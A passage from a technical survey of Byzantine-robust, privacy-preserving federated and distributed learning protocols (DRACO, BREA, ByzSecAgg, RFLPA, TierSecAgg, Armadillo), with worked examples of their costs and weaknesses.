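More recent systems don't provide exact recovery. In *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025) give workers overlapping sets of data, which makes honest workers' messages more alike, and then apply a robust rule. In one test with 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, they split the data into 1,000 parts and gave each worker 40. Training went almost as well as without an attack. Exact recovery would require 110 parts per worker with Hofmeister's method and 210 with DRACO. However, the test was easy because the task was linear regression, all parts came from the same distribution, and the attackers only flipped signs.

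LAD, a method that Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, propose, assigns each worker k of the n parts at random in each round. The worker sends the average gradient over its parts, and the server applies a robust rule. Compared with sending the gradient for a single part, this multiplies the variance of the honest messages by

(n − k) / (k(n − 1))

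With n = 100 and k = 20, the variance falls to about 4 percent of its original value, which tightens the robust rule's error bound by the same factor. DRACO needs 41 gradients per worker to tolerate 20 Byzantine workers among 100. LAD came close to DRACO's results with 20 gradients per worker, in a linear regression with only 100 parameters and different data in each part. LAD's error vanishes only when k = n.

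### What exact agreement demands of the arithmetic

DRACO's repetition code and DETOX look for identical vectors, so honest workers must return exactly the same numbers. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, computing 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001, but subtracting first gives 1. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that varies from run to run. Workers therefore need compatible hardware, the same software and a fixed order of operations. They must also make the same random choices, such as how to crop each training image.

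If honest workers' results differ even slightly, a false result can win the vote. Suppose three honest workers return 7.001, 7.002 and 7.003, while two Byzantine workers both return 1,000. The most common answer is then 1,000. DETOX replaces a group's result with zero if no vector has a majority, which keeps out the false result but wastes the group's work. Taking the median of each parameter within each group would tolerate these small differences. As long as most members are honest, the median falls within the range of the honest values, and here it is 7.003.

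### Why the method does not suit federated learning

In the example with 15 workers, each training example goes to five machines, two of which may be hostile. In federated learning, each client would have to share its private records with four others, which federated learning is meant to prevent. Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that DETOX hurts privacy because it requires the server to own the data, and they leave a version for federated learning to future work. LAD gives every worker a copy of the whole dataset.

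Even if clients agreed to share their data, repeating the work would only check that the gradients were computed correctly. A Byzantine client could contribute photographs with false labels. Every honest worker that received them would compute the same harmful gradient, and the majority vote would accept it.

DRACO suits an owner who has all the data but must train on machines that may be faulty or compromised, such as rented servers or devices whose firmware an attacker altered before delivery. The gradients reveal nothing new to the owner's server, which already holds the data. The workers see the examples they process, so the data should not be confidential. The owner also has to supply the computing power for every repeated calculation.

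## BREA: running Krum on updates the server cannot read

In federated learning, unlike in DRACO, the server should not see any client's individual update, but Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) addresses this with BREA, in which the clients compute the distances on secret shares. The server learns the distances and the sum of the updates it selects.

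### Turning an update into shares that others can check

Secret sharing works on whole numbers, so each client first multiplies every entry of its update by a number q and rounds the result. With q = 1,024, the value used in the tests, an entry of 0.9 becomes 921.6. The client rounds this to 921 with probability 0.4 and to 922 with probability 0.6, so the result is right on average. The rounded numbers are then represented in a finite field, where they wrap around at a prime p (4,294,967,291 in the tests), so −512 becomes p − 512.

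The client then secret-shares each entry with a random polynomial of degree T and sends every other client one point on it, so up to T colluding clients learn nothing about the entry.

A Byzantine client could send points that do not all lie on the same polynomial. BREA therefore uses verifiable secret sharing, in which the client also publishes a commitment to each coefficient, which is a public number ψ raised to that coefficient. For the line 7 + 3x, it publishes ψ⁷ and ψ³. The client that received the value 13 at x = 2 checks that ψ¹³ equals ψ⁷ · (ψ³)². The arithmetic uses a number system in which finding an unknown exponent is believed to be infeasible.

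That protection fails for numbers from a small range. An entry between −1 and 1 becomes one of only 2,049 whole numbers. Anyone can raise ψ to each of these powers once, then use the resulting list to look up every such entry in every update. Adding a random number to each commitment would prevent this, but BREA's commitments contain none.

### A squared distance computed on shares

Suppose two clients hold the numbers 7 and 4 and share them with the lines 7 + 3x and 4 + 5x, as in the earlier example. The parties at x = 1, 2 and 3 hold 10, 13 and 16 for the first number and 9, 14 and 19 for the second. Each party subtracts its two shares and squares the difference, which gives 1, 1 and 9. These answers lie on the curve

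(3 − 2x)² = 9 − 12x + 4x²

At x = 0 the curve equals (7 − 4)² = 9. For whole updates, each party adds up the squares over all d parameters and sends the server one number per pair of clients.

Two points determine a line, but squaring the line's equation produces a parabola, which takes three. In general, the multiplication doubles the degree from T to 2T, so the server needs 2T + 1 correct answers instead of T + 1.

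Byzantine clients may return false answers, which the server corrects with Reed-Solomon decoding, an error-correcting method that needs two extra answers for each false one. To correct one false answer in the example, the server needs five answers, which would be 1, 1, 9, 25 and 49 if all clients were honest. If one is false, the true parabola still passes through four of the points. Any other parabola passes through at most three, two honest points and the false one.

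### Choosing the updates and adding them

Once it has the distances, the server runs the slower version of Multi-Krum, which recalculates the scores after each selection. It then announces the m selected clients. Every client adds up its shares of the selected clients' updates and returns the total, and the server decodes the sum of the updates from these totals. Honest clients can refuse to answer if the list is too short, since a list with one name would expose that client's update. For the same reason, BREA cannot use plain Krum, which outputs a single update.

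If up to D clients drop out, the whole procedure requires

n ≥ 2f + 1 + max(m + 2, D + 2T)

The term m + 2 comes from the robustness proof for Multi-Krum, and D + 2T comes from the decoding. If 20 of 100 clients may drop out and 20 may collude, BREA tolerates at most 19 Byzantine clients, whereas Krum tolerates 48 when the server can read the updates.

Wrapping creates another weakness, because it can make a large distance look small. With p and q as in the tests, the server reads a squared distance correctly only if it is below about 2,048. Suppose a Byzantine client copies an honest update and adds 64 to one parameter. Once scaled to whole numbers, the difference is 65,536. Its square is p + 5, so the server reads a squared distance of 5/q², or almost zero. If the honest clients nearly agree on that parameter, the false update looks about as close to them as the one it copied. BREA assumes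 that p is large enough to prevent wrapping, but no step of the protocol stops a Byzantine client from sending an update large enough to cause it. Armadillo, a later system, checks the size of each hidden update.

### What BREA costs and how well it works

Each client's computation grows with dn², plus a smaller term for making the shares, and its communication grows with dn + n². In a round with 100 clients and 1.66 million parameters, each client sends 99 shares, each as long as its update. At four bytes per number, the shares total about 660 megabytes, compared with 6.7 for the update alone, and take 11 minutes to send at one megabyte per second. Each client then computes 8.2 billion differences, as many as the server computes in ordinary Krum, where it can read the updates.

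The commitments are larger still. With T = 10, a client publishes 11 commitments for every parameter. At 256 bytes each, a common size, one client's commitments total about 4.7 gigabytes.

The server receives about n³/2 answers about distances, or roughly 500 million with 1,000 clients. In a variant described by So and colleagues, each polynomial packs K distances, so the number of answers grows as n² instead of n³, but the server then needs 3K + 2T − 2 correct answers.

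In BREA's main tests, 12 of 40 clients were Byzantine, T was 7 and m was 13, which by the formula allows one dropout. BREA's accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was close to that of plain averaging without an attack. It also held up when 20 of 100 clients were Byzantine and each client had images of only two digits. But the attackers sent random numbers, which Krum should reject easily.

Mai, Yan and Pang (2024) compared BREA with their own system, RFLPA, using 100 clients per round. The table gives each system's accuracy in percent without an attack and when 30 percent of clients are Byzantine.

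| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, random noise | MNIST, wrong labels | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, random noise | CIFAR-10, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98 | 32 | 82 | 76 | 13 | 59 |
| BREA | 94 | 93 | 93 | 70 | 68 | 65 |
| RFLPA | 96 | 95 | 95 | 74 | 69 | 69 |

BREA loses 4 to 6 points when nobody attacks. Neither attack in the table targets Krum's weakness for false updates that resemble honest ones.

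### What the distances reveal

Suppose a hidden update has two parameters, and the server knows another client's update, (0, 0). If the squared distance between them is 25, the hidden update lies on a circle of radius 5 around (0, 0). If the server also knows the update (6, 0), and its squared distance from the hidden update is also 25, the hidden update must be (3, 4) or (3, −4). A third known update, (0, 1), at a squared distance of 18, leaves only (3, 4).

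With d parameters, one known update confines a hidden one to a sphere of dimension d − 1. Each further known update lowers the dimension by one, provided that no known update lies in the flat space spanned by the others. With d known updates, two candidates remain, and with d + 1 the hidden update is fixed. For a linear model with ten parameters, the server can therefore determine a hidden update once it knows 11 such updates.

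For a network with 1.66 million parameters, knowing 20 updates still leaves the possible values of another update on a sphere with over 1.66 million dimensions. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) considers the leak marginal for such networks.

But an attacker can choose the known updates. Suppose one accomplice of the server sends only zeros, and another sends 1 for the first parameter and zeros elsewhere. If a hidden update has first entry g₁ and squared length L, its squared distances to these updates are L and L − 2g₁ + 1. The server can subtract one from the other and solve for g₁, up to rounding. With 20 accomplices, it can read 19 chosen parameters of every client's update in each round. In a model that works from simple word counts, this can show which of 19 chosen words each user typed.

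In BREA, So and colleagues assume that the server does not collude with clients. But a server that can register fake clients does not need real ones to collude with it, and the privacy proof covers only what colluding clients see.

Even an honest server that doesn't collude with any clients learns more than the sum of the selected updates. Suppose it selects clients A, B and C, whose updates are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. It learns that the updates add up to 3.0 and that the squared distances are 0.01 between A and B, 0.01 between B and C, and 0.04 between A and C. From this it can work out that B sent 1.0 and that A and C sent 0.9 and 1.1, but not which of them sent which. When updates have many parameters, the server can still compute each selected update's distance from their mean.

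### Two servers that share the work

He and colleagues, who also introduced client momentum, reduce the clients' work by using two servers. A client splits each number into two random parts that add up to it, such as 12 and −5 for 7, and sends one part to each server. Each server can subtract one update from another using only its own parts, but the two must cooperate to square the difference.

For this they use random numbers prepared in advance. Suppose they hold parts of the difference 3, of a random number 5 and of its square, 25. They reveal 3 − 5 = −2, which discloses nothing because nobody knows the 5. They can then compute parts of

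25 + 2 · (−2) · 5 + (−2)² = 9

One server learns the distances and runs Krum or a similar rule. The other learns only the resulting sum and updates the model. If the servers prepared a fresh random number for each parameter for each pair of clients, they would need 8.2 billion random numbers per round with 100 clients and 1.66 million parameters.

Each client uploads two vectors instead of one, about 13 megabytes for the same network, and exchanges nothing with other clients. If a client drops out, nobody has to recover a missing mask. In a simulation with five clients and 1.2 million parameters, the private version of Krum increased the time per round only moderately.

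In return, the clients must trust the two servers to follow the protocol and never combine what they hold, since together they could read every update. He et al. first allow a server to collude with Byzantine clients, but later assume that it has no incentive to do so. They need this later assumption because the server that sees the distances could otherwise use chosen updates in the way described above.

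### Shorter shares with ByzSecAgg

*ByzSecAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, 2023) keeps a single server but shortens the shares. Each client splits its update of d numbers into K pieces and uses them as the first K coefficients of one polynomial, so each share contains only d/K numbers.

The distance calculation from BREA no longer works on these shares, so clients share the pieces a second time in reverse order. Suppose two updates differ by 3 in their first piece and by 4 in their second. Leaving out the random terms, which start at x², the two polynomials multiply to

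(3 + 4x)(4 + 3x) = 12 + 25x + 12x²

The coefficient of x is 25, the squared distance 3² + 4². The constant term, 12, would reveal the product of the two pieces, so the clients add shares of random polynomials that leave the coefficient of x unchanged and hide all the others. BREA lacks this step, so in the example with 7 and 4 its server recovers the coefficients −12 and 4 along with the squared distance, 9.

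K can be at most (n − D + 1)/2 − f − T. With 100 clients (n), of which 20 may drop out (D), ten may be Byzantine (f) and ten may collude (T), the limit is 20. At K = 20, a client sends the equivalent of about ten updates instead of 100, and computing each distance takes a twentieth of the work.

A client also publishes only 98 commitments, however large the model is. Each commitment covers a whole piece, so an attacker can no longer look up single entries. But these commitments require 32-byte numbers at the usual level of security, which brings the upload to about 530 megabytes. BREA would need numbers of the same length to make its exponents hard to find.

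A trusted authority must generate the public values for the commitments from a secret number, and anyone who knows that number can forge commitments. ByzSecAgg also runs Multi-Krum, so it reveals the same distances as BREA and has the same robustness.

### Comparing with the server's own update

RFLPA compares each client's update with one the server computes itself, instead of measuring distances between clients' updates. The server computes its update on a small, clean dataset, which had 200 examples in the tests. Each client scales its update to the same length as the server's. The server then weights the client's update by the cosine of the angle between the two, or by zero if the cosine is negative. If the server's update is (3, 4), a client that sends (4, 3) gets the weight 24/25 = 0.96, and one that sends (−3, −4) gets zero. With n clients, this rule, known as FLTrust, takes n comparisons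 instead of about n²/2.

Mai and colleagues also pack several entries of an update into one polynomial. Multiplying the packed shares would give the server a separate product for each group of entries, so the clients share their results once more and add up the groups before the server sees anything.

With RFLPA and a model of 1.6 million parameters, each client exchanged about 82.5 megabytes per round, regardless of the number of clients. This was over 75 percent less than with BREA, and 99.3 percent less when there were 2,000 clients. RFLPA also cut computation by over 80 percent, but one client's computation for a round still took 3.4 minutes with 100 clients and 43 minutes with 400, on a 16-core machine that is much faster than a phone.

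The server must have clean data that resembles the clients' data, and a trusted third party must issue the keys that clients use to sign their messages. The server relays the clients' encrypted shares, so the clients don't need the direct connections that BREA assumes.

In principle, FLTrust works even when most updates are false, but the decoding fails if most of the clients' answers are false. With the settings in the tests, the server can correct at most 29 false answers from 100 clients when it decodes the final sum, and fewer if two or more clients drop out. The attackers in the tests sent false updates but seem to have followed the rest of the protocol.

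Besides checking the length of each client's update, the server sees only one cosine per client, but it chooses the update used for the comparison. A dishonest server could choose a vector with 1 for one parameter and 0 for all the others. The cosine would then equal the client's value for that parameter divided by the length of the client's update.

### Encrypting a compressed update

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but it is slow. Mai and colleagues timed three older systems that use it to apply robust aggregation rules to a model with 1.6 million parameters. The server needed at least 30 hours for one round with 100 clients, and up to six and a half days with 400.

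Qin, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, published in September 2025, encrypt much less. They also use FLTrust, with two servers. Suppose a client's update is 3 and its random mask is 5. The first server receives 8, and the second can generate the mask itself. The squared length of the update is

8² + 5² − 2 · 8 · 5 = 9

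Each server can compute one of the squares, but neither can compute 8 · 5 alone. The second server therefore sends its encrypted mask to the first, which multiplies it by 8 without decrypting it, adds up the products for all parameters and returns the encrypted total.

One encrypted multiplication took about 2.9 milliseconds, so a single update with 1.66 million parameters would take 80 minutes. Qin and colleagues first replace the update with a much smaller set of random mixtures of its values, as RandEigen does. At a thousandth of the original size, the multiplications take about five seconds. The servers use the smaller version only to estimate the update's length, so the model still receives full updates.

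In tests on three image networks, compression reduced computation 25- to 35-fold and the data sent between the servers about 17-fold. Accuracy stayed stable when up to 40 percent of the clients were Byzantine. But the encryption keys had only 512 bits, and researchers factored a number of that length in 1999. Secure keys are several times longer and would slow every encrypted operation. The scheme also depends on both a clean dataset and two servers that never collude.

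### Mixing updates that nobody can read

The schemes based on Multi-Krum inherit its weakness when clients' data differ. Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, add nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours:

1. The clients share their updates and the server recovers the distances, much as in BREA.
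2. For each client, the server asks for the sum of the nearest neighbours' updates. It words the request so that the clients cannot tell which updates it wants, a technique known as private information retrieval.
3. The clients hide each sum with a random vector that they all know and the server does not.
4. The server splits the hidden sums into new shares for the clients, who remove the random vectors.
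5. The clients compute the distances between the mixtures, and the server applies Krum or Multi-Krum.

Plain Krum is acceptable here because its output is a mixture of n − f updates instead of one client's update.

Egger and Bitar tested this on MNIST with 40 clients, ten of them Byzantine, and very heterogeneous data. The table shows the highest accuracy (%) reached during training, averaged over five runs. Multi-Krum without mixing represents BREA and ByzSecAgg.

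| Attack | Krum | Krum with mixing | Multi-Krum | Multi-Krum with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough* | 74.0 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 86.9 |
| *Fall of Empires* | 23.5 | 52.2 | 45.5 | 60.0 |
| Reversed signs | 45.5 | 61.5 | 52.8 | 61.1 |
| Wrong labels | 62.1 | 89.7 | 87.1 | 89.3 |

Mixing helped Multi-Krum most against *Fall of Empires* and reversed signs, the two attacks that had reduced its accuracy to about 50 percent. Plain Krum improved most against *Fall of Empires* and wrong labels.

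The scheme requires n to exceed both 3f and 2(T + f), and each client's communication grows with dn². For 100 clients and 1.66 million parameters, that is on the order of 66 gigabytes per client per round. The clients also need a trusted source for their common random numbers, and none of them may collude with the server, because a single client that passed these numbers on would let the server read every mixture. The server also sees the distances between the updates and the distances between the mixtures.

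To reduce communication, Egger and Bitar let clients send a rough estimate of the gradient. All clients test the model along the same few random directions and report only how much its error changes along each. On MNIST, clients sent 64 numbers instead of 7,840, and accuracy with mixing was either higher than in the table or at most about 5 points lower. To fine-tune RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, each of 15 clients sent five numbers per round.

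This compression makes the distances more revealing. The server can work out a five-entry update from its distances to six known updates in general position, so knowing six of the 15 updates would expose the other nine. Five numbers reveal much less about a client's data than a full gradient does, but fine-tuning ran for 20,000 rounds, so the leaks could accumulate.

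## TierSecAgg: counting votes without revealing the tally

BREA reveals the distances between clients' updates because Krum needs them. A sign vote needs only one count per parameter. Ordinary secure aggregation can compute that count without showing the server any individual vote, but the count itself can reveal how some clients voted. TierSecAgg, a protocol from 2026, divides the clients into clusters and computes the winning sign in each cluster without revealing how close the vote was.

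### What a tally gives away

Suppose three clients vote +1, −1 and +1 on a parameter. Secure aggregation gives the server the sum, 1, which reveals that two clients voted +1 but not which two. A sum of 3 reveals all three votes. Even if the clients voted at random, all three would agree on a quarter of the parameters, or about 416,000 in a network with 1.66 million.

If 25 clients voted at random, they would be unanimous on only one parameter in 17 million, but clients with similar data agree far more often. The server also learns more if one of the clients colludes with it. If the votes of five clients add up to 3, exactly one voted minus, and if that was the colluding client, the server knows that the other four voted plus.

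Training needs only the sign of the sum, but masks that cancel can't hide its magnitude, because the server has to see the sum to compute its sign.

### A polynomial that finds the winner

Multi-party computation can add and multiply hidden numbers, so Joo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Hi-SAFE*, rewrote the majority vote as a polynomial. The arithmetic wraps around at a prime p that is larger than the number of clients. For three clients p is 5, so 6 becomes 1 and −1 becomes 4. The polynomial is

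F(x) = 2x³ + 4x (mod 5)

where x is the tally.

| Tally x | 2x³ + 4x | Result modulo 5 | Winning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 1 | + |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | + |
| −1 | −6 | 4 | − |
| −3 | −66 | 4 | − |

The result is the same for a unanimous vote as for a vote of two to one.

Fermat's little theorem gives such a polynomial for any number of clients. It states that yᵖ⁻¹ equals 1 modulo p unless y is a multiple of p. The expression 1 − (x − m)ᵖ⁻¹ is therefore 1 if the tally x equals m, and 0 for every other possible tally. Multiplying it by the sign of m and adding up over all possible tallies m gives F. For three clients this sum is

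(x + 1)⁴ − (x − 1)⁴ + (x + 3)⁴ − (x − 3)⁴ = 32x³ + 224x

which modulo 5 is 2x³ + 4x. An even number of clients can tie, so the designer also has to decide whether a tie counts as a fixed sign or as zero.

### Hi-SAFE and its limits

In Hi-SAFE, the clients never add up their votes openly. They compute powers of the tally by multiplying hidden numbers using random numbers prepared in advance, much as the two servers did in the scheme by He and colleagues. Each multiplication requires messages to and from the server. Each client then holds one part of F(x). In an example with the votes +1, −1 and +1, the parts 0, 2 and 4 add up to 6, which is 1 modulo 5, so the majority vote is +1.

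The polynomial gets longer as the number of clients grows. With 100 clients, each one sends 798 bits per parameter for the multiplications, about 25 times as much as a 32-bit number. Joo and colleagues therefore split the clients into small groups. The server takes the winner in each group and then the majority of the winners. With groups of four, each client sends 18 bits per parameter. In tests with 12 to 36 clients per round on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, grouping left accuracy about the same.

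Grouping can change the outcome, though. Suppose nine clients form three groups that vote (+, +, −), (+, +, −) and (−, −, −). Minus has five of the nine votes, but plus wins two of the three groups. Four Byzantine clients, split evenly between two groups, can therefore outvote five honest ones. The server also learns each group's winner, which reveals more about three or four clients than a single result would about a hundred.

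Hi-SAFE assumes that all clients follow the protocol and stay connected. If one of the parts 0, 2 and 4 goes missing, the other two contain no information about the result. If the client with the 4 sends a 2 instead, the parts add up to 4, which changes the result to minus without anyone noticing.

### One masked opening instead of many multiplications

*TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) is designed to tolerate both dropouts and false parts. The first version, from July 2026, had a single server. The September version has two tiers. Clients, which are devices such as sensors, are grouped into clusters, each with its own edge server, and a cloud server combines the clusters' results.

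Before each round, the devices in a cluster prepare secret shares of a random number a, the mask, and of its powers a², a³ and so on. For each parameter, they then do the following:

1. Each device secret-shares its vote with the other devices in the cluster.
2. Each device adds up the shares it holds, which gives it a share of the tally x.
3. It subtracts its share of the mask and sends the result to the edge server, which recovers x − a and announces it.
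4. Each device uses this number and its shares of the mask's powers to compute a share of F(x). The edge server recovers the winning sign from these shares.

Suppose the tally of three devices is 1 and the mask is 3. The edge server announces 1 − 3 = −2, which is 3 modulo 5. Since the mask was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 4, this reveals nothing about the tally. The devices now know that x = 3 + a, and inserting this into the polynomial gives

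F(3 + a) = 1 + 3a + 3a² + 2a³ (mod 5)

Every device can compute its share of this by itself, because it only has to multiply its shares by known numbers and add the results. The powers of the mask are 3, 4 and 2 modulo 5, and the table shows one way to share them.

| Device | Share of a | Share of a² | Share of a³ | Share of F(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
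| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The last column lies on a line that starts at 1, so plus wins.

The devices need a new mask in every round. If they used the same one twice, the difference between the two announced numbers would show how much the tally had changed.

During the vote, each device exchanges messages with the edge server only twice, however large the cluster is. When Joo and colleagues tested a single cluster of 30 devices and a network with 37,254 parameters, TierSecAgg needed two exchanges and 136 milliseconds of computation, while Hi-SAFE's method needed 31 exchanges and 735 milliseconds. Neither time includes the preparation.

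### Correcting bad shares

The shares of a cluster's result lie on a polynomial, so the edge server can use the same kind of error-correcting decoding as BREA. As So and colleagues explain for their own system, a dropout leaves a gap in the code, and a false share is an error at an unknown place. With n devices in the cluster, e corrupted shares, s dropouts and an opening of degree δ, the edge server recovers the right value if

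2e + s ≤ n − δ − 1

If six devices hold shares that lie on lines, a single curious device learns nothing. When the devices prepare the mask's powers, they multiply two shares, which raises the degree from 1 to 2. The right-hand side is then 3, which allows three dropouts, or one bad share and one dropout. Two bad shares are too many because a false parabola could then pass through as many points as the true one.

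Stronger privacy reduces the number of bad shares TierSecAgg can tolerate. If it protects against t colluding devices, multiplied shares have degree 2t, as in BREA. With 100 devices, it can tolerate nine bad shares when protecting against 40 colluding devices, 24 when protecting against 25, and 34 when protecting against 15.

This decoding corrects malformed shares, those that don't fit the polynomial, but it can't correct a false vote that a Byzantine device shares correctly. For example, if the device votes −1 although its gradient is positive, its shares all fit the polynomial and the vote counts like any other. Enough false votes still decide the result, at the same thresholds as in any sign vote.

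TierSecAgg does not check that each hidden vote is +1 or −1, so a dishonest device can give its vote extra weight. Suppose that in a cluster of three, two honest devices vote +1 and the third splits −3 into shares. The tally is −1, so the dishonest device outvotes the other two. Checking that the shares are well-formed would not catch this, because shares of −3 are as well-formed as shares of −1.

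### From the edge servers to the cloud

Each edge server now knows its cluster's winning sign and multiplies it by the cluster's weight, such as its number of devices. The cloud needs the sum of these weighted votes. Joo and colleagues assume that different companies may run the edge servers, so the servers may lie to the cloud, and the cloud should not see any single cluster's vote.

The edge servers first hide their weighted votes with secure aggregation, which adds random masks that cancel when the votes are summed. Suppose three clusters of five devices each vote +, + and −, so the weighted votes are 5, 5 and −5. The masked values look random but still add up to 5, so + wins.

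Each edge server then splits its masked value into shares and gives one to every edge server. The servers check that the shares are consistent by comparing random combinations of them, then pass the shares on to the cloud. The cloud decodes each masked value and adds them up. If an edge server fails after handing out its shares, the others can still supply enough of them for the cloud to decode its value. With ten edge servers and shares of degree 2, the condition becomes 2e + s ≤ 7, so the cloud can correct three false shares and fill in one missing share for each value.

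The protocol therefore catches or corrects an edge server that hands out inconsistent shares, alters the shares it passes on or later disowns its report. But no check detects an edge server that invents its cluster's vote and shares the false value correctly. If it reports −5 instead of 5, the cloud's sum falls by 10, and the outcome changes if the true sum was below 10. Because of the mask, the cloud could not tell from the reported value whether the server had claimed −5 or −30.

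Voting in two stages also lowers the number of devices an attacker needs. With six clusters of five devices, three Byzantine devices can decide a cluster's vote, and four clusters can decide the outcome. An attacker who can choose which clusters its devices are in therefore needs only 12 of the 30 devices.

### The price of hiding the tally

The table gives the total data sent per round across the whole system, in megabytes, with six clusters of five devices. The smaller network uses motion-sensor data to recognise activities such as walking, and the larger one classifies the images in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

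| Data sent | 37,254 parameters | 454,922 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sign votes | 0.14 | 1.71 |
| Ordinary updates, 32 bits per parameter | 4.47 | 54.59 |
| TierSecAgg, devices | 4.19 | 51.18 |
| TierSecAgg, edge servers and cloud | 1.84 | 22.52 |
| TierSecAgg, preparation | 94.5 | 1,154 |

Each device sends six 5-bit numbers per parameter, four to the other devices in its cluster and two to the edge server. Hiding the votes therefore takes 30 bits per parameter, which loses almost all of the saving signSGD makes by sending one bit instead of 32. For a network with 1.66 million parameters, a device would send about 6.2 megabytes, compared with 0.2 for plain signs and 6.7 for an ordinary update. In a single cluster of 30, each device would send numbers to 29 others, raising the upload to 155 bits per parameter.

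The preparation takes much more data, about 21 times as much as sending ordinary updates, and the devices have to repeat it every round because they can't reuse a mask. They can do it while they train, but the data still passes over their connections. If the devices generate part of the random numbers from common seeds, the preparation for the larger network falls from 1,154 to about 495 megabytes, and their other traffic falls from 51 to 26 megabytes. Privacy then depends on the attacker having limited computing power, whereas the shares themselves are secure against any amount of computation. A smaller prime would also reduce the traffic. These figures use 31, but a cluster of five could count its votes modulo 7.

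Computation is less of a problem. On one processor core, a device's part of the vote took 9 milliseconds for the smaller network and 119 for the larger. The cloud took 0.28 seconds for the larger network when all shares were correct and 2.4 seconds when it had to correct some.

### What the accuracy tests measured

When all devices are honest, TierSecAgg trains like an unprotected vote with the same clusters. For the dropout and attack tests below, Joo and colleagues compared the single-server July version with plain sign voting and Hi-SAFE. They reported one score for both of these baselines because both compute the same vote.

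On Fashion-MNIST with 14 clients per round, the accuracy of the older methods fell from 77.8 to 65.6 percent when one client dropped out and to 57.2 percent when five did. TierSecAgg stayed at 77.8 percent throughout. A 12-point fall is surprisingly large for a plain vote that has lost one of 14 voters, but it would be less surprising in Hi-SAFE, where one missing part makes the result unreadable. TierSecAgg can count a client's vote only if the client shared it before dropping out.

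On MNIST with 21 clients, three adversarial clients lowered the accuracy of the older methods from 90.0 to 83.6 percent, and four lowered it to 81.9. TierSecAgg again kept its full accuracy, even with five adversarial clients. The privacy threshold t was 10, and an opening of degree 10 among 21 clients tolerates at most five bad shares.

These results apply to clients that corrupt their shares. Joo and colleagues conclude in a theorem that, within the decoding limit, training converges as if there were no adversaries. That is true only if the adversaries first share honest votes. An attacker who wants to harm the model would share a false vote instead, and TierSecAgg protects against that no better than a plain vote does.

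### What the winning sign still reveals

Even without the tally, the result reveals some information about each vote. If three clients vote at random and plus wins, the probability that any given client voted plus is 75 percent. It is 69 percent with five clients and 58 percent with 25.

Devices that work with the edge server can learn much more. Suppose two of the five devices in a cluster do this and both vote minus. If plus wins, the other three must all have voted plus. With random votes, this happens on one parameter in eight. In a Hi-SAFE group of three, a single accomplice that votes minus learns both other votes whenever plus wins, which happens on a quarter of the parameters. Joo and colleagues estimated the remaining leak in Hi-SAFE as the chance that all clients agree on every parameter. That chance is negligible in any real network, but it does not measure what an accomplice can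 learn about single parameters.

TierSecAgg's privacy proof covers an edge server that is curious but follows the protocol. An edge server that breaks the protocol could learn whether a vote was unanimous. If the edge server of a three-device cluster adds 2 to the masked number before announcing it, the devices unknowingly compute F(x + 2). A tally of 3 then gives 0 and a tally of −3 gives 4, while tallies of 1 and −1 both give 1. Joo and colleagues state that they do not consider such attacks.

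The cloud does receive a tally, the weighted sum of the clusters' votes. If six clusters of five devices produce a sum of 30, all six voted plus. The sum reveals more when clusters differ in size. With clusters of 3, 5 and 9 devices, each combination of votes has a different sum, so the cloud can always work out how every cluster voted. A cluster's vote is less sensitive than a device's, but in a cluster of three it is still a strong hint about each device's vote.

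Even this protection requires the edge servers to keep their masks from the cloud. If some share them, the cloud learns those clusters' votes and the sum of the remaining clusters' votes. If all but one share them, that sum is the last cluster's vote. Joo and colleagues consider the assumption most reasonable when separate organisations run the cloud and the edge servers.

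## Armadillo: checking each hidden update against a limit

TierSecAgg does not check that a hidden vote is +1 or −1, so a device that shares −3 can outvote two honest ones. Ordinary updates can be any size, so a malicious update hidden by a mask can do unlimited damage. One remedy is for each client to prove that its update lies within a permitted range, without revealing the update. The server then adds up only the updates that pass. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this with a single server, even if some clients try to sabotage the round. It does not compare clients' updates with one another, so the server, unlike BREA's, does not learn the distances between them.

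### Proving that a hidden number is within a limit

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a client has published G⁷, where G is a public number, and wants to prove that it knows the exponent. It picks a random number, say 20, and sends G²⁰. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 3, and the client answers 20 + 3 · 7 = 41. The verifier checks that G⁴¹ equals G²⁰ · (G⁷)³. The answer 41 reveals nothing about the 7 because the 20 was random and kept secret, and a client that did not know the 7 could not reliably answer a random challenge.

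BREA's commitments have the form Gᵛ, where v is the committed value, so anyone can find a v from a small range by looking it up in a list of powers of G. Armadillo's commitments to updates have the form Gᵛ · Hʳ, where H is a second public number and r is a random number that only the client knows. The same commitment could stand for any v, so a list of powers doesn't reveal which one the client used.

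To prove that a hidden number is at most 10, the client uses the fact that every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares. If its number is 7, it computes 10² − 7² = 51 and finds that 51 = 7² + 1² + 1² + 0². It commits to all five numbers and proves that their squares add up to 100. A client whose number is 11 would need four squares that add up to 100 − 121 = −21, and no such squares exist.

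But the arithmetic wraps around at a prime q, so −21 becomes q − 21, which is a sum of four squares. The client therefore also proves that all five numbers are far too small for their squares to wrap around. BREA has no such check, so a difference of 65,536 could be treated as almost zero.

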